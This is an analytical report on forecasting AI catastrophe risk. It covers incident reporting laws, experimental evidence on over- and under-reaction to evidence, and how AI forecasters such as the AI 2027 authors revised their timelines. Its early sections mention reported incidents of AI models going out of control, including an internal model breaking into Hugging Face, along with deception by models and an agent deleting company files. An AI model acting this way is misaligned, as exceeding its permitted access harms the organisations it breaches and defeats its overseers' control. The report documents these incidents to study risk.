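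The public learned of the recent incidents through independent researchers, the companies themselves, the organisations whose systems were breached, and government testers, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies mostly decide how, when and what to report. KQED, a public broadcaster in California, asked how often models have gone out of control at companies that chose not to mention it, which nobody outside those companies knows.

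Companies also have a reason not to keep good records. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that a detailed account of a harm is what a plaintiff's lawyer would want to find. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages in a case about social media addiction, and about two thousand similar suits were waiting on the outcome. If courts hold AI companies liable more often, the number of recorded incidents could fall even if the number of harms does not.

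### What the reporting laws cover

Mandatory reporting could make the incident record much more regular, as California's rules on self-driving cars have done. Three laws require AI developers to report incidents or soon will, including New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which applies from 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for the most advanced models |
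|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Incidents covered | Death or injury from a stolen or out-of-control model; catastrophes; some deception by models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Death or serious harm to health; serious harm to property or the environment; major disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
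| Who receives reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | State authorities | The EU's AI Office |
| What the public gets | An anonymised summary every year from 2027 | No disclosure required | No disclosure required |

An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) gives California's deadlines, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives New York's. According to the committee, SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

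SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had been hurt, and KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. According to Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover the known cases at Anthropic and Meta or the one on the German website. The RAISE Act was not yet in force.

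OpenAI reported the Hugging Face case to the EU's AI Office, but it's unclear how far the law required it to. LawAI explains that the Act's definition of a serious incident was written before the section on general-purpose models. "Property" in that definition seems to mean physical objects, and Hugging Face suffered no physical damage. The European Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding.

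The model most responsible for the break-in was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, and the Act may cover only models on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, was also involved, and that gave the company a clearer reason to report. An incident caused only by internal models might never be reported to the AI Office. According to LawAI, the AI Office got no report from OpenAI about RubyGems, and the company has not said whether it filed one about the Australian portal.

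The table also includes cases that no reporting duty covered. Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI published their accounts voluntarily, and Anthropic itself told the US government about the visa applications. In October a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and began designing a disclosure process, but federal agencies then published practices that Hoefer describes as voluntary.

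Even where a law applies, outside forecasters will see very little. California's legislature exempted the incident reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) can share them with the governor, legislators and the federal government, but the public gets only the yearly summary. That summary will not name the models, according to Johnson (2025). Large developers also have to send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months, according to Cal OES. These summaries are also confidential. The European Commission may share information with American regulators, but has no duty to publish it.

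A summary without event dates would be little use for building a reporting triangle, and an annual one would be slow. California could solve much of this without naming any company by publishing, for each quarter, the number of incidents that happened and the number of those that developers had reported by each later date.

The laws also cover only a small part of AI use. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and LawAI notes that public data don't confirm whether OpenAI's internal model exceeded that threshold. Matias and Zhang are more concerned about agents built on freely available models. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and in many of these cases no large developer monitors what the agent does.

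GovAI and LawAI recommend that developers also report near misses, and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Broader reporting would have covered most of the 2026 cases, and it would let forecasters learn from events that are common enough to count, without waiting for a disaster. But reports would rise sharply in the first years even if models behaved no worse, and the old growth factors would no longer apply. California is reviewing its definition of an incident. If the state widens it, forecasters should keep a separate count of the incidents that would have qualified under the old definition, and start a new triangle for the rest.

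## Experiments and surveys on over-reaction and under-reaction

A forecaster with a properly corrected incident count can still change an estimate too much or too little. Psychologists and economists have measured both errors, mostly with coins, cards, sports bets and economic forecasts.

### Strength and weight

Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but nobody knows which side. One person spins it three times and gets three heads. Another spins it 17 times and gets ten heads and seven tails. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between heads and tails matters. It is three in both cases:

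odds = 1.5³ = 3.4, or a probability of 77%

Most people find three heads in three coin spins much more convincing than ten heads in 17. Griffin and Tversky (2012), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, a reprint of their 1992 paper, distinguish the strength of evidence (how extreme it is, such as the share of heads) from its weight (how reliable it is, such as the number of spins). They found that people pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight. Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001) note in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* that this can explain both overconfidence and underconfidence. People are too confident after a small, extreme sample and not confident enough after a large, moderate one.

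A video of an AI agent deleting a company's files is strong evidence with little weight, because it shows one case out of an unknown number. A rise in agents' failure rate from 10 to 11 per million tasks is less striking, but over a billion tasks it means 11,000 failures instead of 10,000, a far larger increase than chance could explain.

### Weak and strong signals

Griffin and Tversky mainly varied the samples people saw, whereas Augenblick and colleagues varied how informative a single signal was. They told 500 online participants about two decks of cards, one with mostly spades and the other with mostly diamonds, in mirror-image proportions. A computer chose a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants gave the probability that the card came from each deck. If the first deck is 90% spades, the correct probability for that deck after seeing a spade is 90%. The decks had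 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the arithmetic awkward. More accurate answers raised the chance of a bonus.

Nearly everyone moved in the right direction. On average, the size of the move followed this formula:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

where strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. (This is a different use of the word from Griffin and Tversky's.) Converted into answers, the formula gives:

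| Correct answer | Likelihood ratio | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 1.1 | 53.8% |
| 64% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 90% | 9 | 83% |

Participants over-reacted to signals weaker than 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, and under-reacted to stronger ones. They treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and very strong ones as about two thirds as strong. Earlier experiments had mostly found under-reaction, but those that used a single card or ball of this kind had never tested a signal weaker than 60%.

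Augenblick and colleagues' explanation is that people know which way to move their estimates but only roughly how far, so they lean towards a medium-sized move. If so, the crossover should depend on what counts as medium in each setting, and it does. In a follow-up where the decks were not always equally likely at the start, the crossover was 68%, a likelihood ratio of 2.1. In a third experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each made or missed shot, and the researchers compared their answers with estimates from a calculator based on past games. The fans gave shots in the first quarter about 1.6 times the correct weight and shots in the fourth less than two thirds of the correct weight. The fitted crossover in that experiment was a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, so a forecaster can't assume that 1.8 applies in other fields.

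Betting and financial markets show a similar pattern. Nobody knows the correct probabilities in these markets, so the researchers compared movement with uncertainty reduction, the test described earlier, and used the time left as a stand-in for signal strength. Their betting data covered more than 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events. In all five sports, the probabilities implied by the bets moved too much early in the game and too little towards the end. These two errors partly cancel over a whole game, which helps explain why Augenblick and Rabin found movement and uncertainty reduction close to equal in the same data. Prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of US shares, moved too much until about ten days before the options expired.

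The market results are less conclusive than the experiments, because other mistakes, such as neglecting the starting probability, can also cause excess movement. But professional traders with money at stake made errors much like those of volunteers guessing about cards, so the pattern probably occurs outside the laboratory too.

### Predicting errors from revisions

Economists have decades of surveys in which professional forecasters predict inflation, growth and interest rates, and every forecast eventually meets an outcome. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, used them for a simple test. It fits a line through past forecasts:

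outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + unexplained part

The left side is the forecast error, and the bracket on the right is the latest revision. If forecasters used their information fully, the revision could not predict the error, and *b* would be zero. After an upward revision, the outcome tends to be above the new forecast if *b* is positive, which indicates under-reaction, and below it if *b* is negative, which indicates over-reaction.

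*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) reports that Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a slope *b* of 1.2 for the average forecast of US inflation. Ignoring the constant *a*, this means that when the average forecast rises by 0.5 points, inflation tends to exceed the new forecast by 0.6 points. The forecasters should have raised their forecast by 1.1 points, so they made only 45% of the needed revision. In general, this share is 1/(1 + *b*).

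### The average and its members

Bordalo and colleagues ran the same regression on individual forecasters as well as on the average. They used 22 series from two US surveys, each with around 40 forecasters at a time. The slope for the average was positive in 17 of the 22 series, but the slope for individuals was negative in 14. Six of the series show the range:

| Series | Slope for the average | Slope for individuals |
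|---|---|---|
| GDP before inflation adjustment | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Housing starts | 0.40 | −0.23 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Three-month interest rate | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Federal government spending | −0.43 | −0.59 |

A group can under-react while its members over-react, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI agents' failure rate is either 8 or 12 per million tasks, with equal probability, so every forecaster starts with an estimate of 10. Each forecaster then sees a private audit, whose result is equally likely to be two per million too high or two per million too low.

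If the true rate is 12, half of the forecasters see 14 and half see 10. Those who see 14 know the rate is 12, because an audit of a true rate of 8 could show at most 10. Those who see 10 cannot tell whether it is 12 minus two or 8 plus two, so they stay at 10. The average forecast therefore rises by one to 11, which is still one too low. If the true rate is 8, the average falls to 9, which is one too high. The slope for the average is 1, which looks like clear under-reaction.

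Yet no member has made a mistake. Those who revised are exactly right, and those who stayed at 10 are too low half the time and too high the other half. Members' revisions don't predict their errors, so the slope for individuals is zero. The average lags because each forecaster has only one audit and nobody has combined the audits.

Now suppose every forecaster reacts 50% too strongly, which is about the average over-reaction Bordalo and colleagues estimated. Forecasters who see 14 go to 13 instead of 12:

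| Reaction to the audit | Forecast after seeing 14 | Forecast after seeing 10 | Average forecast | Slope for the average | Slope for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% too strong | 13 | 10 | 11.5 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

The second row has the same signs as most of Bordalo and colleagues' data. Anyone who sees only the average can't use the sign of the slope to tell the two cases apart.

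As in the simpler test of revisions described earlier, careless reporting can produce a negative slope for individuals, here because the same slip affects both the revision and the error. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by using revisions for one quarter to predict errors for a different quarter, and the slope stayed negative. Typing errors are therefore an unlikely cause, though the check can't rule out a passing mood that affects all of a person's forecasts. Rational forecasters who are still learning how the economy works can also make predictable errors, as explained in the discussion of slow trends. The tendency to over-react is strong, but even individual forecasters under-reacted for unemployment and short-term interest rates.

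Whether to push a group's average further in the direction it has moved depends on what its members know. In the example, a reader who sees the average rise from 10 to 11, and knows that each forecaster had a separate audit and reacted correctly, can conclude that the true rate is 12. If everyone had read the same audit, the average would already reflect all their information. Benchmark scores are public, so a panel's response to them gives little reason to extrapolate. A panel gives more reason if it includes people from several AI companies who have each seen different internal incidents.

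### Too little at first, too much later

Over-reaction can also follow under-reaction. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, traced how forecasts respond to the main shocks that drive recessions and booms. Forecasts of unemployment and inflation moved too little at first and overshot later. The explanation they favour is that people each have different, noisy information and tend to expect changes to last longer than they do.

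Suppose a shock raises some rate by 4 points and the effect halves every quarter. Forecasters on average recognise 40% of the current effect in the first quarter, 80% in the second and all of it in the third. They also believe that three quarters of the effect will carry over to the next quarter, when only half will. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Quarter | Current effect | Average forecast for next quarter | Actual effect next quarter |
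|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The first forecast is too low because most people have not yet noticed the full shock. Later forecasts are too high because everybody has noticed the shock and expects it to persist. A survey taken soon after the shock would find under-reaction, and one taken six months later would find over-reaction, even though the forecasters' habits had not changed.

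Something similar could happen after a wave of AI incidents. Estimates might rise too slowly while only a few companies know the details, then stay high after those companies have fixed the fault. The two phases need different corrections, so a forecaster first has to judge how widely the news has spread.

### Frequent small revisions

The best evidence on how good forecasters update comes from a four-year tournament with more than 400,000 predictions on nearly 500 geopolitical questions. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) measured separately how often forecasters revised their predictions and how much they changed them each time. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions, while the least accurate tended to restate their first answer or make rare, large changes.

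Small steps are partly a sign of skill and may not cause it. According to the researchers, people who moved in small steps got their advantage from their initial forecasts. Someone who starts close to the right answer has less to correct. A poor forecaster who starts at 5% when the evidence supports 40% will do worse by copying the experts' two-point moves. Frequent updaters, however, looked at more information and improved over time, and their approach is easier to imitate.

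The result also fits most geopolitical questions, where many weak signals arrive one after another and each justifies only a small revision. But in the first section's example, one strong signal, a real attack close to the feared scale, justified a jump from 20% to 60%. A forecaster who limits every revision to five points would need eight to get there, and the last seven would be predictable.

### Predictions for AI evidence

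If the card results carry over to AI, people will over-react to routine benchmark results and under-react to rare, decisive evidence. Suppose a forecaster whose estimate is 20% sees ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Together the results have a likelihood ratio of 6.2, which justifies an estimate of 61%. A forecaster who misjudges each one as the card formula predicts would end up at 74%. If the same amount of evidence arrived as a single result, they would reach only 50%.

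But people's reactions also depend on how the evidence is grouped. Augenblick and colleagues' participants reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength, as Griffin and Tversky had found earlier. Someone who reads ten results in one long report might therefore under-react, while someone who follows the same results day by day might over-react. When participants had to pay for information, they also bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones. The AI equivalent would be to follow every model release closely and give little time to a careful trial.

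People's reactions may also depend on the question they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information for two tasks. Participants under-reacted when judging the hidden state behind a signal and over-reacted when forecasting future outcomes. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, describe the same split between earlier experiments and economic surveys, and add that over-reaction is more common at longer horizons and for short-lived changes. After a surprising hacking result, a person might therefore make too small an increase in their probability that models can now attack power grids, and too large an increase in their forecast of next year's damage.

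All of these predictions are uncertain, mainly because the people in these studies had far more practice at their tasks than anyone has at predicting AI catastrophes. Bettors learn the result within hours, and economic forecasters within about a year. In the card experiments, the errors shrank over 12 to 15 rounds. A person who has estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe for ten years has never seen one of those estimates settled, so their errors could be considerably larger.

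The direction of the errors is uncertain too. A spade always favours the deck with more spades, but a company's disclosure of a break-in by its own model may mean that its models are more dangerous or that its monitoring has improved. Augenblick and colleagues expect people to under-react when they are unsure which way a signal points. However, the model in Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, predicts over-reaction when the setting is complex and the signals are noisy, which is also true of AI. Neither paper measured these effects on AI risk.

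Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression could show whether a forecaster over-reacts or under-reacts on questions with early answers, such as next spring's benchmark scores or the number of incidents a database will list. It needs dated forecasts, at least one revision of each and a definite outcome. A forecaster whose slope on such questions is −0.3 would have good reason to make smaller revisions to similar forecasts. Applying the same correction to an estimate for 2050 would be a guess, because slopes differ even between unemployment and housing starts in the same survey.

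## How AI forecasters have updated

Enough AI forecasts have reached their resolution dates to compare them with what happened. They cover benchmark scores, revenue and the speed of research, but not catastrophes. They still show how far forecasters misjudged the early steps in the process that leads to harm, and how they reacted afterwards.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters. They forecast threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and tried to change one another's minds. The first 38 of the 172 questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these with the forecasts. On AI, both groups had expected much less:

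| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. These ratios multiply to about 65, which would be very strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress if the results were independent. But all four depended on the same improvement in language models, so the combined ratio is probably much closer to that of a single result.

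Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million, respectively. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Expecting faster progress in every technology because of the AI results would have made the green technology forecasts worse.

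Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule. This is partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen.

The organisers also checked whether people who did well on short-run questions held different views about long-run risk, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, luck affects each person's score considerably, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. For now, a good short-run record is little reason to prefer one person's estimate of catastrophic risk over another's.

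### A forecast that came true during the survey

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose catastrophe estimates appeared in the first section. The institute sometimes repeats a question, so the answers can show how the same people change their minds. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked panelists how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity.

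According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Over the nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% went up by more than a point, and 11% went down by more than a point. The averages moved little partly because increases and decreases offset each other.

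Nobody can say yet whether that shift was too small, but another forecast in the same survey could be checked against new data almost at once. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

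An increase in the time horizon from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of the year implies a doubling time of about seven months. That matches METR's original estimate from March 2025, but by January 2026 METR had measured a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about 5.8 hours by December. The panel's members seem to have extended the older trend or expected a slowdown. One strong model can exceed a trend, but the faster trend had already been public for nearly three months by 20 April.

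### From faster progress to higher risk

Forecasters who underestimate capabilities may not underestimate risk by the same proportion. In LEAP's next survey, the median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 1% chance if progress is slow and a 5% chance if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute defines slow progress as AI remaining only a capable assistant, and rapid progress as AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

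Suppose a forecaster accepts both numbers, treats these as the only two possibilities and gives rapid progress a 20% chance. After a run of strong results, they raise that to 40%:

risk before = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

risk after = 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%

The chance of rapid progress has doubled, but the risk has risen by less than half. Even if rapid progress were certain, the risk would be only 5%. A forecaster who raises their estimate to 10% after a benchmark result must also have changed their mind about how dangerous rapid progress would be, and the result may provide little evidence about that.

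The calculation in the example works for one person's estimates but not for medians from a panel. Suppose three forecasters give risks of 1%, 0.1% and 4% under slow progress, and 2%, 5% and 20% under rapid progress. The medians are again 1% and 5%. If all three put the chance of rapid progress at 20%, their overall risk estimates are 1.2%, 1.1% and 7.2%. The median of these is 1.2%, whereas combining the two medians gives 1.8%.

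LEAP's data show the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert put overall risk at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Combining the 2050 medians as above would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress. The 2100 medians, which were 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, would imply about 38%. Both figures are for the chance of rapid progress by 2030, so they should be the same.

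### A capability that arrived years early

The institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* includes a conditional forecast whose condition was met early. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The researchers had existing models tested and found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already reached it.

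Taken at face value, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%, five times their baseline. Anyone who stayed at 0.3% needed a reason, which could be that passing the test so early suggests the test is easier than it looked or less relevant to making a weapon.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a pass implies a risk of 2.7% if the test measures real help well and 0.3% if it measures it poorly. If both are equally likely at first, the average risk is 1.5%. But if a pass by 2025 had a 10% chance with a good test and a 40% chance with a poor one, a pass by that date lowers the probability that the test is good from 50% to 20%. The risk is then 0.2 × 2.7% + 0.8 × 0.3% = 0.8%. The early pass still justifies more than doubling the baseline, but not the fivefold increase to 1.5%.

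The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders could bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. A forecaster who learned of the early pass and new safeguards at the same time would have had to account for both.

### Capabilities, revenue and the wider economy

Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress, as they had in the 2022 tournament. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, but AI experts also expected it to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months took about six to 18 months.

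| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
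| GDP and employment | No large effect by now (most forecasters) | No large effect |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

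He offers two explanations for his misses. He underrated small gains at low benchmark scores, for the reason given in the section on benchmarks. He was also unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The second of these may not have been a mistake. Suppose the old trend leads to a score of 20% and the new one to 60%, and a forecaster considers them equally likely. The average forecast is 40%, which will be 20 points off whichever trend holds. Like the rational forecasters in the discussion of slow trends, this forecaster will look biased because only one of the two futures happens. Keeping the forecast halfway would have become a mistake as evidence for the faster trend accumulated. Todd reports that he corrected both problems by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards.

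The forecasts of small economic effects were accurate, but they were also easier to get right. GDP would probably have looked much the same by October 2026 if AI had stalled in 2025, or if it had improved even faster and companies had taken a few years to adapt. The accuracy of these forecasts is therefore weak evidence of who understood AI best. It does show that forecasts of adoption and economic effects can be right even when forecasts of capabilities are wrong. For example, FrontierMath scores reached their expected 2030 level more than three years early, while the share of work tasks done with AI was within the range Todd had considered likely.

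### Claims that AI had stalled

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many commentators took its modest improvements as a sign that AI progress was slowing. METR's data allow a simple check. On the original version of its tasks, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes. OpenAI released GPT-5 113 days after o3, so with a doubling time of seven months, a forecaster should have expected:

94 × 2^(3.7/7) = 136 minutes

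METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about 138 minutes. The result was also close to expectations on the revised tasks, where the faster trend predicted 220 minutes and METR measured 214. On this measure, GPT-5 was almost no evidence of a change in the speed of progress. Someone who had expected a sudden leap was right to give up that expectation, but not to expect a slowdown instead.

Progress was also close to the schedule of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the scenario's predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September. Progress therefore took about six months to cover the scenario's first five months, or about 83% of the predicted speed.

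*The GenAI Divide* (2025), a study of company pilots by MIT's Project NANDA, prompted similar claims that month. It reported that 95% of organisations were getting no measurable return from generative AI. Slow adoption, discussed earlier, could produce this result even if the technology is useful, but news reports often treated the finding as evidence that the technology didn't work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finding like this has an 80% chance when AI tools are useful and a 95% chance when they aren't. Its likelihood ratio is then only about 1.2 in favour of the tools not being useful. The later growth in revenue counts against the strongest reading, that customers had no use for the tools.

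METR's trial, which found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19%, deserved more weight because it assigned tasks at random. But it was a single trial of 16 people using early-2025 tools. In July 2025, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved his median date for expert-level AI from 2031 to 2033, citing both the slowdown and errors in his group's model. He didn't say how much each contributed, so we can't tell whether he over-reacted to the trial. People who used it to predict that AI would not speed up programming in 2026 clearly over-reacted.

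### Four revisions by one group

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes its forecasts along with the reasons for them, so outsiders can see why its members changed their minds. Its first large correction came from fixing mistakes that critics had found in its original model. The fixes moved one median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman programmer from August 2027 to November 2029, according to its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

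In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original April 2025 model had, so this shift should not be added to the earlier correction. *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks down the five-year shift. About two years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Another two came from projecting slower growth in computing power and staff, and from accounting for the computing power that experiments need. The remaining year came from updated parameters, including 0.6 years because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than expected. New data about AI therefore explained only about an eighth of the five-year shift.

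Newspapers reported the later dates as a leading expert pushing back the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several of these articles contained substantial errors. A reader who lowered their own estimate because "AI has slowed down" would have been responding mainly to a change in a forecasting model, much as a GDP nowcast can fall after economists re-estimate its parameters.

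The dates then moved earlier again. The table gives medians for an "Automated Coder", an AI system so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast published | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

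Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They switched to version 1.1 of METR's tasks, added new models and shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to about four. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The change may count some evidence twice, since Opus 4.6 had also helped to steepen the trend. METR (2026) had warned in January that the forecasting model's results depend heavily on how sharply time horizon growth accelerates, on which there is little data.

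In response to such problems, the August forecast added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method extends the growth of (uplift − 1). Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x and the doubling time at five months:

doublings needed = log₂(19/1) = 4.2

time needed = 4.2 × 5 months = 21 months, or until May 2028

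The full model, which lets growth accelerate, gave earlier dates. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all pointed to about the same time, and he became slightly more confident. But he chose the parameters for all three, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the group may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed its existing views. They also stated for the first time that all their forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Earlier forecasts were unclear on this, so the August forecasts are not strictly comparable with them.

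Kokotajlo's sequence of forecasts isn't very improbable for a rational forecaster, though three in a row moving the dates earlier may look like under-reaction. In December he gave a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by late 2029. In August he gave 90% by April 2030, which suggests about 88% by late 2029. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% can have up to a 57% chance of reaching 88% at some point.

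His comments in December are better evidence. He thought AI progress was more likely than not to slow within a year or two, partly because companies could not keep expanding one kind of training so quickly. Yet he had private information that suggested earlier dates, and he expected to revise his forecast in that direction. He kept his median the same and widened his uncertainty in both directions. If he expected the revision to be towards earlier dates on average, and didn't just think that direction was more likely, he should have changed his forecast in December.

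The group also grades *AI 2027* itself. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August they had raised this to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they used and how they combined them. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, which had its largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's annualised revenue that month at around $65 billion.

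### Was the November revision warranted?

The largest revision came on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from the assessment that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive. He had also given a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly a system that makes human AI researchers unnecessary, would arrive before 2029. After the assessment, the whole group thought it likely to arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

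A result with a prior probability below 4% should make a forecaster doubt the model, but how much depends on how reliable the result is. Suppose the forecaster was 90% confident in the model and gave the other 10% to a faster world in which such a result had a 40% chance. If METR's figure is exact, the likelihood ratio is 10 (40% divided by 4%), and the probability of the faster world rises from 10% to 53%. Now suppose METR would report an effect this large 15% of the time even when the true one was smaller. The report then has an 18% chance under the model and a 49% chance in the faster world. The ratio drops to 2.7, and the probability of the faster world rises only to 23%. (Apart from the 4%, these numbers are invented.)

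METR's figure is very uncertain because its range for the overall acceleration was wide and AI's share of it was a guess. Yet one of the group's main methods kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7x estimate. These were the model's most extreme futures, which nobody had been able to test, and their median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2x effect in May produced later dates, so the result depended on an estimate for a month that METR had not set out to measure.

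Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of them used Anthropic's own reports of automation or uplift, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. The group also could not determine why its model had been wrong, so it is hard to know what to change.

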